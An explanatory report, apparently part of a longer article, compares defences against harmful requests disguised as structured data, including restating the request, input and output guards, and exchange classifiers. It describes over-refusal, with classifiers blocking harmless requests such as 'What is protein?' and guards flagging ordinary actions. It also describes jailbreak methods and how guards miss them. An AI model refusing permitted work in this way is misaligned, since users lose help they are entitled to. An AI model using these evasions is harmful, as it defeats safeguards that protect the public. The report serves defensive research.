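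A fair test of whether refusal training carries over to new formats would leave some formats out of the training. Researchers could train one copy of a model on harmful and harmless requests written as sentences, and another on the same requests written as sentences, JSON and SQL. They would then test both copies on RDF, AMR and a newly invented notation, including harmless requests to check comprehension and over-refusal. If the second copy refused more harmful requests in these untrained formats while still helping with the harmless ones, training on a few formats would have improved refusal in others. No published study appears to have run this test on data formats.

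## Translating, filtering and checking at the time of use

Developers can retrain their own models to refuse harmful requests in more formats. A company that builds an application on someone else's model usually can't, but it can put checks around the model. One check rewrites the input before the model answers, and others screen the input or the answer. Model developers use such checks too, on top of safety training. They are quicker to update than a model, but they add time or computing cost and can block harmless requests. (DataFilter, which strips hidden instructions out of retrieved data, deals with a different problem.)

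### Restating the request before answering

The simplest check has the model put a structured input into an ordinary sentence and then decide whether to answer that sentence. A harmful request should then meet the refusal it would have met in plain English. Zou and colleagues designed a version of this to defend against their own QueryAttack. With the four rye-bread triples from the first section, it would work roughly like this:

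1. The model picks out the content wanted (step-by-step instructions), the object (rye bread) and the source it might come from (a guide to baking in a home oven).
2. It describes the query in plain language: "How do I bake rye bread in a home oven, step by step?"
3. It responds to that sentence, in this case with a recipe.

Besides translating the statements, the second step turns them into a request. A more literal version would be "Instructions for baking rye bread in a home oven exist, and they have steps." That sentence contains no request, so a model judging it alone might find nothing to refuse. To use this defence on RDF, an operator should have the model restate the triples together with any instruction that came with them.

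Zou and colleagues tested the defence on 50 AdvBench requests, each written in the style of Python, C++ and SQL, and counted a success if any style worked. They compared it with paraphrasing, which rewords the input, and with three kinds of random perturbation, which insert or replace some of its characters:

| Model | No defence | Paraphrase | Random perturbation | Restate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
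| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 94% | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-4 (preview) | 92% | 72% | 86–94% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 90% | 70–72% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 68% | 54–66% | 76% |

The paper reports the size of each change instead of the starting rates, and two of those figures are wrong, though neither error changes the conclusion. Gemini's fall from 100% to 36% is 64 points, but the paper gives 74. The average reduction for the three models that improved most should therefore be 60 points instead of 63. The paper also reports that paraphrasing raised Llama's rate by two points, but the other Llama figures imply four.

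Restating the query worked far better than the other methods on three models but hardly at all on GPT-3.5, where the number of requests that succeeded fell only from 41 to 38. Zou and colleagues don't explain the exception. GPT-3.5 may have restated the queries badly, or restated them well and answered anyway.

Paraphrasing and perturbation are suited to stopping attacks that rely on a fragile string of odd characters, which stops working after small changes. A harmful request written as an SQL query isn't fragile in this way, because its words stay readable after a few typos. Perturbation still helped somewhat on GPT-3.5 and Llama, perhaps because they had more trouble reading damaged queries. If so, perturbation would also make them worse at answering harmless queries.

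The comparison covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often the models still answered harmless queries after restating them.

### What a restatement can lose

Zou and colleagues used the same model to restate the request and to refuse it. A separate guard model can instead decide whether to refuse. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on two open models that accept images. Each model copied out any text in an image and restated the request in plain language. A guard then screened the restatement, and if it passed, the model answered the original prompt.

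They disguised 100 HarmBench requests in eleven ways. Five used text, including formal logic, Base64 and the program-based jailbreak CodeAttack, and six used images, including a flowchart. None used RDF, SQL or JSON, so CodeAttack is the closest to a request written as data.

Restating also did worst on CodeAttack. The guards blocked 97.4% of the harmful requests in plain text, 43.4% of the same requests inside CodeAttack's program, and only 18% to 27% after restatement. With one of the two models, Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of the original CodeAttack prompts and 21% of the restated ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model has to assemble the harmful content in such a prompt, and that a prose description leaves out the signs a guard looks for.

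A summary of a graph could omit its purpose in the same way. "This graph describes baking" accurately summarizes the rye-bread triples, but a guard couldn't determine from it what the user wants.

The obvious remedy is to screen both the original and the restatement, and block the request if either looks harmful. These are the results for two of the five guards with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, where an attack counts as a success if any of the eleven disguises worked:

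| | Guard alone | Guard reads restatement | Guard reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, attack success | 77% | 68% | 43% |
| WildGuard, harmless prompts refused | 48.2% | 62.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, attack success | 66% | 78% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3, harmless prompts refused | 29.0% | 33.2% | 35.5% |

Without a guard, the attack success rate was 89% and the model refused 25.8% of the harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose harmless prompts that look harmful, so the model would refuse ordinary users less often than the table suggests. Still, none of the 30 combinations of guard, model and method kept attack success at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of these prompts. Restating also took 2.2 times as many model calls and 1.9 times as long as using a guard alone.

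*DoubtProbe* (2026) describes a defence that simplifies and reconstructs a request, then treats the loss of parts relevant to possible harm as a warning sign. On graphs, it would have to distinguish a disguised request from a harmless one that loses content in conversion.

### Guards that read one format better than another

A guard can also misjudge content in a format it can read. The cleanest evidence comes from guards that check the actions of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools. An agent might book a hotel with a JSON record, a line of Python or a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system). *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested eleven guards on the same actions written in all three forms and as sentences. Software made the Python and shell versions and converted them back to confirm that nothing had changed, a check that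 the RDF and SQL studies lacked.

Four of the five specialised guards blocked many more harmless actions when the format changed from JSON to shell commands. On a test set with 868 harmless actions, the false alarm rate rose from 7.8% to 29% for TS-Guard and by 27 to 47 percentage points for the other three. The fifth, StepGuard, barely changed. Among general-purpose models acting as guards, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts on this test set, and Claude Sonnet 5's false alarm rate rose by 2.5 percentage points.

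An unfamiliar format can therefore make a guard too strict as well as too lenient. The size of the effect is uncertain for three of the four guards, because they normally judge whole plans or histories and did poorly even on JSON. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five specialised guards are too few to show why one held steady.

Their remedy was a forty-line parser that turns the Python or shell version back into JSON before it reaches the guard, which restores the original verdict exactly. This works only because the conversion is reversible, and it wouldn't work on arbitrary code written by an agent. *DecipherGuard* (2025) similarly detects requests disguised in Base64, simple letter-shift ciphers or Zulu, and converts them to plain language before Llama Guard screens them. It doesn't convert requests in other formats.

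RDF suits this method well in one respect, because standard software can convert Turtle, JSON-LD and RDF/XML into the same plain list of triples, so a guard would need to handle only one layout. But the guard would still receive triples, and parsing them doesn't reveal what the user wants done with them.

Guards can also learn from paired examples, as models can in safety training. The list of risks in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same encoding. One harmless example is "Hello World" encoded in Base64.

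### Matching a prompt to a graph of safety knowledge

KG-DF, the defence by Liu and colleagues that stores facts in a knowledge graph, screens a prompt by its subject matter. It works in four steps:

1. In advance, GPT-3.5 Turbo writes sentences about 16 safety topics, such as economic harm, and 15 general ones, such as daily life. It then extracts triples from the sentences to form the graph.
2. When a prompt arrives, GPT-3.5 Turbo extracts its keywords.
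3. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning, finds the triples in the graph closest to those keywords.
4. The system adds these triples to the prompt as a warning. The protected model puts the warning into a sentence and judges whether to answer.

The prompt itself never becomes a graph.

Liu and colleagues tested KG-DF against PAIR and TAP, which automatically reword requests. On open models, they also tested it against GCG, which adds computer-optimised strings. On GPT-4, KG-DF cut PAIR's success rate from 34% to zero and TAP's from 20% to zero. On Vicuna 7B, an older open model, it cut PAIR's from 88% to 6%. Across five models, it wrongly flagged 3% to 8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Ratings of answer quality rose, from 82% to 89% on GPT-4, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the general facts in the graph. Defending against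 GCG took 7.1 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a US cent per prompt, while a written reminder to follow safety guidelines took 2.5 seconds.

The graph may account for only part of the reduction in successful attacks. The written reminder alone cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 to 4%, though its false-alarm rate was 7%, compared with 4% for KG-DF. The results also depended on how the model used the warning. When the system simply attached the triples to the prompt, 13% of attacks succeeded, but none did when the model had to judge the warning first. Liu and colleagues don't report a version in which the model makes this judgement without the triples.

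None of the three attacks used structured data. Keywords should be easy to extract from triples with readable labels, and much harder if the labels are codes. But reducing a graph to keywords discards the relations between things, which are its main content, so a question about preventing burglary and one about committing it could yield much the same keywords.

He and Wang propose a filter that would keep those relations by parsing every input into a graph of its meaning and searching the graph for harmful patterns. Like the reverse step of restating a graph as a sentence, parsing can drop part of the request, which would leave the filter with a harmless graph. Someone would also have to define the harmful patterns, which is difficult because a recipe and instructions for a weapon can have exactly the same graph structure. He and Wang also suggest training models on sentences paired with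 graphs, and checking whether generated code does something harmful regardless of how the request was framed. They did not test any of these proposals.

### Checking the answer

A guard that reads the output doesn't have to understand the request's format. If someone writes a request for harmful instructions as triples and the model replies in English, the guard only has to judge the English. All the guards in *Blind, Not Weak* read only inputs, and Zhang and colleagues note that checking the answers could still catch what those guards missed.

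Anthropic has published the most detailed results for such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples generated from written rules about permitted and restricted content, and varied them using translation, rewording and known jailbreaks.

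With classifiers based on rules about chemical weapons, the model refused more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute.

An output check loses its advantage if the answer is also disguised. The guard may be able to decode an answer in Base64, but some answers make no sense without the request. Suppose a graph calls the dough "n1" and the oven "n2". A guard that read only "leave n1 in n2 for 50 minutes" could not tell that this was a recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had beaten the earlier system both with answers of this general kind and by scattering a request across a longer input, such as a codebase.

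Their solution is an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes the answer. This often made requests scattered across an input detectable, because the model put the pieces back together in its reply. To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues first added a lighter classifier that passes only suspicious exchanges to the main one. They later replaced the lighter classifier with a probe that reads the protected model's own activations.

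They paid people to attack each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious jailbreak was one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Computing cost, relative to the first | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
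| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost savings are clear, but the differences in robustness are less certain. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, so finding only two could easily be luck.

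Disguising a request and its answer also makes the answer worse. Two attacks that disguised both lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce performance less.

Neither paper appears to give separate results for RDF, SQL or JSON requests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but the first looks for dangerous topics instead of jailbreaks. To catch a request written as triples, that stage would have to recognise the topic from the graph's labels.

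### Harmless requests caught by the filter

The refusal rate depends on how cautious the developer chooses to be, so a rate of 0.05% does not necessarily mean that over-refusal is a minor problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin unusually wide for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026, because of the model's skill at hacking and biology. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

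At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some of the blocked requests were plainly harmless, such as "What is protein?", an example from Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. With the safeguards, Fable 5's accuracy on one set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

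Anthropic's later changes show that a developer can quickly make a classifier stricter or looser. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The Fable 5.1 system card reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 has.

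These classifiers target subjects, but their mistakes could especially affect people who work with structured data. Anthropic lists log analysis, firewall configuration and debugging among the harmless uses that its cybersecurity classifiers may block by mistake, and all three involve a lot of data files and code. Anthropic has not published false alarm rates by format, so outsiders can't tell whether a log file is more likely to cause a refusal than a question about one.

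### Choosing between the checks

| Defence | Where it acts | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating, same model | At the start of the answer | A longer answer | The model restates the request badly, or answers it anyway |
| Restating, then a guard | Before the model answers | About twice the time | The restatement loses the intent |
| Exact conversion by a parser | Before the guard | Very little computing | The format is unknown or has no exact rule |
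| Safety graph (KG-DF) | Before the model answers | Several seconds per prompt | The keywords lose the relations |
| Guard on the input | Before the model answers | One extra model call | It misses a format, or blocks harmless uses of it |
| Guard on the answer | During the answer | From very little to about a quarter more computing | The answer is encoded, or makes sense only with the request |

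For an application that accepts RDF from users, a guard that reads the answer together with the request looks like the best starting point, because it doesn't depend on a perfect translation and can check what the model wrote. Restating the request could help as an additional check, but adding checks on the input can increase refusals of harmless prompts. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, these refusals increased in all ten pairings of guard and model when the guard read both the original request and its restatement instead of the restatement alone.

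The right choice also depends on the application's purpose. A recipe assistant does not need RDF input and could reject it outright. A tool for editing knowledge graphs has to accept RDF, so its operator would need to test the guard on ordinary, harmless graphs before relying on it.
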